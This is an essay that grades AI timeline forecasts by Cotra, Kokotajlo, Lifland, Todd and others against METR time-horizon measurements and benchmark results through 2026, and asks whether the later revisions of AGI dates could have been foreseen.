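In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up recently. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

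In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which meant the record had more than doubled in two and a half months. For the year to end at 24 hours, progress would have had to slow to one doubling in the remaining ten months. By March, Cotra was calling her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

However, the 12-hour figure was very uncertain. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement alone couldn't show whether AI had barely improved on Opus 4.5 or had already passed the top of Cotra's range for December. METR had few very long tasks, and it had estimated, not timed, how long many of them would take a person. Cotra relied more on the individual results. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some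 of the time, though only four reliably. AI agents had also written a browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

Cotra also argued that very long tasks may not be much harder than long ones. A one-hour debugging job is difficult to divide among several people, but a year-long software project is usually a collection of smaller jobs. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might plan a project and assign the pieces to others, and the measured horizon could then grow without limit. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who don't understand the whole might take two months.

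METR published its next large set of measurements on 20 November, using a suite with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a human working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If we take a working week as a 50% horizon of 40 hours, AI had reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast over a month before the forecast's deadline. She had given a result at least that high about a one-in-five chance, so this was a moderate miss.

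Her March guess may be closer. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, it would reach just under 100 hours by the end of December. But other estimates made in between were far too high even for existing models. For example, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, used a different index of AI ability to extrapolate a horizon of 87 hours for a model announced in April. That is more than double what METR appears to have measured for later models on its new tasks.

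Even a precise measurement would be open to dispute, because METR has to decide how long each task takes a person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied those human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow. A measured horizon of 40 hours could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, a span that covers most of Cotra's January range and extends well beyond it. This makes her estimate of how fast horizons grow easier to grade than her figure for December.

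### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI progress. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had expected a chatbot boom in 2023, with training runs costing over $100 million and revenue that more than covered them. He had also expected the United States and China to start fighting over chips in 2024, but they started in 2022. He predicted that developers would then care less about model size and more about letting models work for longer before answering, and that AI assistants would become useful in 2026.

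In the essay, Kokotajlo predicted that new factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024, but the factories were late and the shortage got worse. He also predicted that AI propaganda and censorship would drive political groups onto separate versions of the internet, and he now thinks he was probably wrong. He was right that developers would build AI agents but wrong about how they would train them. He expected them to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in coding, mathematics and web research.

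The misses went in both directions. Kokotajlo was too early on chip factories but underestimated chatbot use, expecting hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026, where he now counts billions. The grading was informal, since the essay gave no probabilities and he was one of the two graders. He told Collier that he had been lucky to get the exact years right. When she asked how much the essay should raise her trust in *AI 2027*, he said it should count for something, but that the newer scenario covers more technological changes and so is harder to get right.

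### How fast reality is moving through *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* makes enough numerical predictions for a stricter test. The AI Futures Project calculates a pace for each one, where 100% means that progress is on the scenario's schedule. If AI takes 12 months to reach a level that it reaches in nine months in the scenario, the pace is 75%.

One early miss was on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. In the discussion under tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter noted that the scenario had the top score reaching 85% by the end of August 2025. The best score rose from about 64% when the scenario came out to about 75% that August, roughly half of the expected gain.

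In early 2026 the group put the overall pace at about 65%, a figure that depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within each category first, which gave between 58% and 66%. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

By the summer, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, but it had also changed what it counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, left out the Chinese company's computing power for lack of data, and assessed the speed-up from public models and the speed-up inside companies separately. Dropping an earlier prediction that missed, such as the one for SWE-bench, raises the average even if nothing new has happened. AI may well have sped up between the two assessments, but the rise from 65% to 70–90% is weaker evidence of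 that than it appears.

The group also converts the pace into a date. It counts from April 2025 and takes the scenario's Automated Coder to arrive at the start of 2027:

date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

| Pace | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| 60% | Early March 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | About the end of July 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |

The formula assumes a constant pace, but in early 2026 the group expected training computation and the number of researchers to grow more slowly later. Allowing for this slowdown moved the scenario's whole takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, a bigger change than any in the table.

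A pace below 100% means the scenario was somewhat too fast, but not necessarily that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected too much, because their medians were later than the scenario's dates. Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Measured from April 2025 to the middle of each year, reaching in 2028 what the scenario reaches in 2027 requires about 70% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median of 2031 requires only 36%. So by the summer of 2026, progress was at least as fast as Kokotajlo's median implied and about twice as fast as Lifland's, though slower than in the scenario they wrote together.

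The scenario was also too slow in places. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's speed-up of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario was too fast on politics, because it had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which didn't happen.

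### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd was the only forecaster in FutureSearch's graph who moved his dates earlier during 2025, and he also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts were closer but still too low. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect whatever these leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

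Todd made most of his forecasts in August 2025, on a panel with experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

| Quantity | Other forecasters | Todd | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
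| Annualised AI revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion (all leading companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

Three of Todd's five graded forecasts fell inside his intervals, and the two that missed were both much too low. The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He writes that it seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

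He traces his errors to two habits. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in percentage points when they were growing by multiples. A score that doubles at each step goes from 2% to 32% in four steps, while one that gains two points each time reaches only 10%. He says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

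Todd's scoring is biased towards finding forecasts too low, because he published it in October 2026 and many of the forecasts were for the end of December. A forecast that is too low fails as soon as AI passes it, whereas one that is too high can't fail until the deadline. His revenue forecast of $225 billion and Cotra's guess of 100 hours may prove too high, but in October both still counted as open. The timing can't explain the results for FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro, where AI reached two or three times the forecast score early, but it makes the general pattern look more one-sided than it may be once the year is over.

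The ranking of groups is also less certain than the overall direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines an earlier tournament, from 2022, in which the most and least accurate groups of experts and superforecasters differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit that kind of program. In AI, a forecaster first has to choose which trend to extend, and Todd's worst errors came from that choice.

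### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

The clearest lesson for longer forecasts is that forecasters who correct the growth rate in next year's benchmark forecast should, to be consistent, also correct their AGI date. Someone who expects AGI after 12 more doublings of the time horizon, at six months each, would predict it in six years. If they learn that horizons are doubling every four months, the same reasoning gives four years. Cotra's 2020 model had the same weakness, since its low rate of algorithmic progress affected every year of the forecast.

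But a single mistake can produce many low forecasts. If a forecaster doubted that the faster trend of 2024 would last, their forecasts for FrontierMath, competitive programming and time horizons would all have been too low. By the formula for correlated revisions, five questions with an average correlation of 0.5 carry less information than two independent ones. Once a forecaster has corrected the mistake, as Todd says he has, the old misses are no longer a reason to expect the next forecast to be too low.

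The size of the correction also depends on how much of the remaining progress to AGI the benchmarks measure. A forecaster might put AGI ten years away, allowing five years for the skills that benchmarks test and another five for skills they don't, such as choosing which research is worth doing. If the benchmark skills arrive twice as fast as expected, the first part shrinks to two and a half years and the total to seven and a half. A second forecaster who also started at ten years, but thinks the benchmarks cover everything, would cut the total to five, even if both had made the same mistaken predictions about test scores.

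METR's November results partly support the first forecaster. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, which may explain why it has improved faster at those.

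In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports an even larger gap in data from inside OpenAI and Google. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's measure give horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as either company's. Dividing the *AI 2027* ratios by the METR ratios suggests that the scenario's horizons are about three times too long for METR's own kind of task. The rest of the gap reflects the difference between such tasks and everyday research.

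A constant gap would matter less than Naam's figures suggest. If real work lagged METR's tasks by a constant factor of 33, it would be five doublings behind, or about 18 months at the current rate. His more important finding is that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. If it keeps widening, forecasts based on METR's trend will be too early by a growing amount, though four months is a short time to establish a trend.

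The scale itself is also in doubt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people two minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI has units of equal size, so nobody can say whether a model is a big improvement or a small one. That seems too strong for forecasting, where a measure only has to predict what AI will do next. But unequal units do mean that AI can beat a benchmark forecast by a wide margin without being equally far ahead on the way to AGI.

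The best evidence that the gains carry over is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it concerns the speed of research at a company, not just test scores. Outsiders can't check much of it because most of the key evidence is confidential. If AI is already speeding up AI research as much as METR thinks, weak judgement hasn't stopped AI from being very useful, though it could still stop AI from replacing researchers.

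In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. In March, after raising the time horizon she expected AI to reach from 24 hours to over 100, she thought 10% was about right again. She expected research judgement and creativity to hold AI back, and the software tasks on which AI had surprised her tested little of either.

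## Whether the revisions could have been foreseen at the time

A revision counts against a forecaster only if there were good reasons to make it earlier. Cotra, Lifland and Todd mostly expected too little progress, but a forecast that looks obviously wrong in 2026 may have been reasonable when they made it. Finding out requires looking at what people wrote before each revision.

A forecaster could have foreseen their own revision if they already had the facts and arguments that later moved them but hadn't used them. A better-informed contemporary could have foreseen it if they had good reasons to expect it. If nobody had good reasons beforehand, the revision was foreseeable only in hindsight, even if somebody guessed right. When dozens of people publish dates, a few will always turn out to have been early enough, so a contemporary's reasons need checking as well as their date. People's memories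 of having expected fast progress should be treated more cautiously than documents, because those memories may have changed over the years.

### Warnings about the 2020 forecast

Cotra wrote most of her *Draft report on AI timelines* before July 2020 and posted it that September without having worked in all the feedback since July. According to the report, some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that her probabilities were too low (quoted in Karnofsky 2021, *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*). They put more weight than she did on the anchors that require little computation, and on her own argument that her model estimates when one expensive route to transformative AI will become feasible, while someone might find a cheaper one first. Cotra thought that other omissions roughly offset that possibility.

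She was also open about the uncertainty in her estimate of algorithmic progress, the input that later caused the most error in her forecast. She said she had spent the least time on it, wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in her adjustment, and expected some readers to prefer adjusting in the other direction. She also capped the total gain from better algorithms, a choice that has had less attention. The cap by 2100 was 100-fold for the short-horizon anchor and 10,000-fold for the long-horizon anchor. At the threefold yearly rate that researchers later measured, progress would reach the first cap in just over four years and the second in a little over eight.

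So in 2020 Cotra knew that the number was unreliable, but not whether it was too high or too low. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed the same weakness, and Astral Codex Ten's post-mortem quotes him telling readers to be even more skeptical of her results because of it. But this was almost an aside. His main complaint was that the model depended on Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power per dollar, and that this growth had to continue. Someone persuaded by him would have widened the forecast, and might well have moved it later.

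Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, did say which way the dates should move. The essay is an imagined conversation in which he tells Open Philanthropy that its dates are too late. He argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. Cotra could extrapolate the first, but Yudkowsky thought nobody could measure the other two. He wrote that knowledge "is a ratchet that usually only turns one way", so the most efficient known way to build AGI will need less and less computing power.

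That argument doesn't establish much by itself, because Cotra's model already assumed that algorithms would improve. It shows a predictable error only if her rate of improvement was too low. Yudkowsky offered a test of that rate. If computing requirements halve every two to three years, then a programmer using only the techniques of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players. He found this absurd, because neural networks with more than a few layers barely worked in 2006, however much computing power they had.

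Cotra could have run this test in 2020. She might have objected that it was unfair, because she treated steady improvements and breakthroughs separately and the period included deep learning, the biggest breakthrough in the field. Yudkowsky would reply that a forecast reaching to 2050 has to allow for another breakthrough.

The discussion under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* came closer to identifying the actual mistake. Kokotajlo wrote that a halving time of two and a half years seemed too slow, since it described ordinary progress and left out the important ideas that arrive about once a decade. Paul Christiano described a comparison of old and new chess programs, in which modern software would have let a team win the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than 1,000-fold. Hardware looked more important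 for that goal, but software looked far more important for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could hardly reach it with any amount of computation.

Cotra's main source had measured progress by how little compute a newer system needed to match a 2012 result. Christiano's comparison suggested that this method understates progress at the frontier. Cotra had also relied on his summary of an older study of algorithms. So by the end of 2021, someone who advised her had publicly described the relevant effect, though only for chess and without drawing any conclusion about her dates.

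More direct evidence appeared in the comments on Cotra's August 2022 update. A reader had heard from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI and others that newer data suggested algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, and asked whether she still assumed it took two and a half years. Late that year, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, published a list of his disagreements with her model and reran it assuming faster algorithmic progress.

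| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Time for the computation needed to halve | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2 to 3.5 years | 22–41% |
| Her main source, on image recognition, 2020 | 16 months | 68% |
| The newer data mentioned by her reader, 2022 | 1 year | 100% |
| Hobbhahn, late 2022 | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 54–70% |
| Later measurements | About 7.6 months | 200% |

Everyone who corrected Cotra's forecast moved it in the right direction, but nobody in the table moved it far enough. Hobbhahn's version of her model gave a median of 2036, and his personal median was 2041 because he allowed for wars, financial crises and other disruptions. A year later he wrote that his median was 2030 or earlier, a shift of more than a decade, even though he had already found the faulty input in her model. He had also expected hardware prices to fall more slowly than Cotra did,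 and later said he had probably been wrong.

How foreseeable the error was therefore depends on the date. In 2020, Cotra could have avoided part of it by not assuming slower progress than her source reported, but she couldn't have foreseen the rest. By August 2022, better-informed contemporaries could see the direction of the remaining error, but she left the rate unchanged. They could therefore have foreseen that she would move her dates earlier, as she did in 2023 and 2025, but not by how much.

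Cotra's revision of August 2022 was different because it came mostly from other considerations. She already knew in 2020 that her model left out feedback from investment and from AI systems doing research. At Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson had a working spreadsheet of his successor to her model by December 2021, according to a colleague who helped build it and described it four years later. The version Davidson published in 2023 moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra's ten-year move was almost the same size, and she could have foreseen much of it.

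Yudkowsky's reasons have held up less well than his conclusion. He suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stall not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4, and that AGI would need a different approach. That stall hasn't happened. Astral Codex Ten credits him with a looser argument that doesn't depend on a stall. In this version, AGI would come early either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better in the meantime. That was a good reason to doubt 2050. But GPT-4's successors would also have surprised anyone who had adopted Yudkowsky's whole view in 2021.

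### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied within weeks that Yudkowsky had mistaken the purpose of the model, a point Karnofsky had already made elsewhere. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He reasoned that if a brute-force approach would probably work by a certain date, AGI should probably arrive by then, whether through that approach or a cheaper one. He called the result a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky rejected even the soft upper bound because he doubted that the brute-force approach would work at all.

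Karnofsky has turned out to be closer to the truth on that point, but his defence makes the revisions that followed look more predictable. If an estimate is a soft upper bound on the date, the best guess should normally be earlier than the estimate. Karnofsky's 2021 median was later than the estimate, at about 2060. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* he explained that he and Cotra had both adjusted towards later dates "for generic 'burden of proof' reasons", he more than she, instead of adopting the dates that seemed most reasonable from the report alone.

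Whether that adjustment was a mistake depends on the reason for it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the evidence supports a 25% chance of AGI by 2036 but reports 15% because a startling claim needs strong support. As AI becomes more impressive, the claim stops sounding startling, and the forecaster moves up to 25% without learning anything new about the date, a revision they could have predicted. But if forecasts of this kind have usually been too early, 15% may be the forecaster's best estimate, and they have no reason to expect to raise it. Moravec's original date had passed without AGI, so Karnofsky had some grounds for caution, but he described the adjustment as a general inclination and didn't derive its size from past errors.

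One reader pointed out that if AGI may be close, the burden of proof in deciding what to do shifts to those who want to wait. Karnofsky agreed, and said he often acted as though AGI were 10 to 15 years away, partly because his work would matter most in that case. Someone who knew only his median of 2060 would have had a poor idea of how seriously he took an early date.

The two men also argued about Platt's law, a half-joking rule that AI forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. Yudkowsky thought it suspicious that Cotra's 2020 report gave 2050. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely, that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people had read the same report and arrived at 15 years or less. The rule would not have helped predict Cotra's revisions. Under it, her 2022 forecast would have been 2052, but she gave 2040.

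### The Oxford medians of 2017

Some people already had dates in the 2030s in 2017. That year Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, asked well-known members of its staff to draw curves of their probability of AGI over time, without seeing each other's. The medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord, whose own median was 2034, published them in December 2025. He took the figures from the original curves, so they don't depend on his memory, but he released them after they had begun to look accurate.

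The group's middle estimate was 2034, 16 years earlier than the median Cotra gave three years later. If AGI arrives around 2030, six of the eight medians will have been within about six years of the correct date. The earliest and latest medians were far apart even though the forecasters worked together, and the earliest, 2024, has already proved wrong.

These medians are decent evidence that an informed person could hold an early date in 2017. They are weaker evidence that such a person had good reasons for it, because only the dates survive and not the arguments. A colleague of Ord's recalls a scare about AI timelines that year. AlphaGo and its successor had shaken people, and a couple of leading machine learning researchers were saying that AGI might be five years away. The colleague thinks those researchers were right that scaling up existing methods would work, but gave a date that was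 much too early. Someone who had adopted their forecast would have expected AGI in 2022 and then had to move the date later.

The staff had also chosen to work at an institute concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. In 2021, Lifland gave that sort of selection as his reason for discounting early dates. It would have been a fair reason to discount the staff's dates too, even though the discount made Lifland's own forecast worse.

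### Informed people who expected slower progress

Consulting other experts in 2020 could have moved Cotra further from the truth. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares several forecasts that Karnofsky used. A survey of AI researchers gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, ten years later than Cotra's median. A model that started from base rates gave an 8% chance by 2036, compared with her 15%. She thought most economists would also have called her dates too early.

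The survey is less one-sided than its median suggests. Karnofsky read it as giving about a 20% chance by 2036, and the comparison put the figure at 25%. Both are higher than Cotra's figure, so deferring to the researchers would have raised her probability of AGI within 16 years but moved her median a decade later. An older and smaller survey, from 2014, had put the median for human-level AI at 2040. Overall, expert opinion didn't clearly favor earlier or later dates.

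Superforecasters, who had excellent records on other subjects, were much further off. In the 2022 tournament, they expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra's model had projected a $1 billion run for 2025, which was close to right. The difference in spending affects when a training run becomes affordable. In the example of a 10^33 FLOP run that costs $10 billion in 2045, a developer who will spend only $300 million has to wait until about 2051.

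The superforecasters could discuss these questions with specialists during the tournament, and they still expected far less. Investors may have made a similar mistake. One participant in the 2025 debate recalled that some of Open Philanthropy's advisers had earned unusually high returns by betting on faster AI progress than the markets expected. If so, a few people around Cotra were better informed than most investors.

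In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest inviting people to change its mind about AI. Yudkowsky, who has cited the contest as evidence against the organisation, says all the prize money went to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk. He thinks this was predictable, because institutions reward critics who push them further in the direction they already lean. The judges may instead have found those essays better argued. Either way, well-placed readers in 2023 could still be more impressed by the case for later AGI, even after ChatGPT, so the direction of the revisions can't have been obvious to everyone who looked at the arguments.

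### The argument of December 2025

In December 2025 Yudkowsky asked publicly whether he had been unfair to Open Philanthropy. He believed it had let forecasts like Cotra's guide its funding, and that people inside it who expected AGI in less than 30 years had been free to talk but not to direct much money. He asked for evidence against this.

People who had worked with the organisation replied that many of its staff had expected AGI within 30 years. One thought that most of its money for AI safety had gone to work aimed at scenarios with early AGI and high risk. Another participant remembered a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took early dates seriously but wanted this kept quiet, for fear of drawing others into the race to build AI. These recollections were offered during an argument about blame, but they agree with what Karnofsky wrote in 2021 about acting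 as though AGI were 10 to 15 years off.

If they are right, an observer could have predicted Cotra's revisions without knowing anything about AI, because a person whose colleagues mostly hold earlier dates will probably move towards them. Cotra had noticed that pressure herself in 2022. But her original forecast would be unreasonable only if it had been possible to know at the time that her colleagues were right.

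The sharpest objection to Yudkowsky was about his own dates. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030, though Astral Codex Ten noted in 2022 that he hadn't been entirely serious. In December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which would start in September 2028. One participant took this to mean that his median date for human extinction was late 2028, and guessed that Cotra's 2020 forecast would have implied about 2056 for AI able to kill everyone and keep the economy running. On that reading, Yudkowsky was closer than Cotra only if such an AI arrives before 2042, the midpoint.

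A date well before 2042 now looks more likely, so the comparison favours him. But it treats a grim remark as a median forecast, and in the same message he had guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here". He objected that he had never offered a timeline. He had told Cotra that neither of them knew, but that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her dates were too late. This criticism is legitimate, since someone can spot a lopsided estimate without having a better one. But he deserves less credit if it turns out right than he would for a correct date, because a direction is much easier to get right.

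Another participant worked out how much credit an early forecaster could claim. Cotra gave AGI a 15% chance by 2036, and someone who believed in early AGI might have said 40%. If AGI arrives by then, the early forecaster will have given that outcome 2.7 times as much probability as Cotra did. If it doesn't, Cotra will have given that outcome 1.4 times as much probability as the early forecaster did. Yudkowsky has one recorded success of a similar size. He and Christiano both thought AI was unlikely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but Yudkowsky gave it a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%.

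Kokotajlo recalled that around 2020 he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each input to the value he believed, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who uses it, and suggested that Kokotajlo had started from a feeling and looked for inputs to match. Kokotajlo thought working with the model had changed his feeling, but admitted it was hard to be sure.

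His published statements from the time are better evidence than his memory. In November 2020 he published a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030. In the 2021 discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, he wrote that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough for transformative AI with 2020 methods, and that Cotra gave this only even odds. So he was using the same model as Cotra at the time, but he reached an earlier date and gave a reason for it. His example shows that using the model didn't commit a forecaster to a date near 2050. It doesn't show that Cotra should have chosen his inputs, because in 2020 neither of them had a measurement of how much computation transformative AI would need.

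### Lifland's long fall

Lifland did not make full use of the forecasts and arguments available to him in 2022. In July of that year his median was 2050. Cotra published her median of 2040 the next month, and by the end of October Metaculus also had 2040 for its strong version of AGI. The reader who told him in 2022 that his surprises all pointed one way had given him an argument for moving further. Lifland now thinks Cotra's update may have contributed to his move to 2038 by January 2024. If it did, he took up to 17 months to act fully on a public document.

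GPT-4 came out during those months and provided new information, so he could have foreseen only part of the move. A contemporary such as Kokotajlo would have expected more of it. Lifland's moves from 2035 to 2031 depended partly on RE-Bench scores and a model that didn't yet exist in 2022, and nobody could have forecast those from his published reasoning. Someone could have guessed, as the reader did, that he would keep moving earlier, but the only evidence for this was that he had already been doing so.

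### The turns of 2025 and 2026

Nobody is on record as predicting that forecasters would lengthen their timelines in 2025 and then shorten them in 2026. The forecasters' disagreements did imply some of the lengthening. In April 2025 Lifland's median was three years later than Kokotajlo's, so Lifland must have thought Kokotajlo would probably have to move his date later. Kokotajlo did, by about two years. But Lifland also moved his own date later, by four years, which his forecast gave no reason to expect.

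Part of Lifland's revision came from flaws in his model that an outside critic found after he published it. The flaws were there in April, and he could have caught them with more checking. But before anyone had looked, there was no reason to expect that correcting them would make the date later rather than earlier. For a few weeks after finding them, the critic could have predicted the direction.

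The August 2025 revisions depended more on events. Greenblatt had thought a jump in time horizons was possible, but it didn't come, and a forecaster couldn't have moved a date later for that reason until the jump had failed to appear.

The April 2026 shortening was easier to foresee. Greenblatt had reported in August 2025 that time horizons were doubling every 135 days that year. But he used 170 days in his extrapolation, which gave four years until AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Using 135 days would have given about three years and two months. In January 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland were still assuming a doubling time of 5.5 months, or roughly 167 days. In April Lifland adopted 4.5 months, or about 137 days, which is almost exactly the 2025 rate Greenblatt had reported.

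All three had settled on a figure between the faster recent trend and the slower long-run one, as Todd says he did with his own forecasts. That was a reasonable hedge in August 2025, when the recent trend covered only a few models. By January, before METR revised its measurements, the recent trend had more support. So Kokotajlo and Lifland could have foreseen a good part of the April revision, using a number from a post that Kokotajlo had read and cited as his reason for moving later.

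In 2025 Todd moved his dates earlier while the others moved theirs later, so he came closest to anticipating the turn. Some researchers at AI companies had also kept to early dates throughout. They were better informed than outsiders because they could see internal tools. But their employers' leaders had been slightly too optimistic over the same period, so an outsider would have been right to discount the researchers' dates somewhat.

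The November 2026 revision relied on METR's access to confidential data at Anthropic. Kokotajlo and Lifland couldn't have had that evidence in August, but Anthropic's staff were already experiencing the acceleration it described. Kokotajlo had the staff's survey answers when he made his August forecast, but he assumed slower growth than those answers implied, partly in deference to Lifland. Within three months, Lifland himself was forecasting automated AI researchers in 2027.
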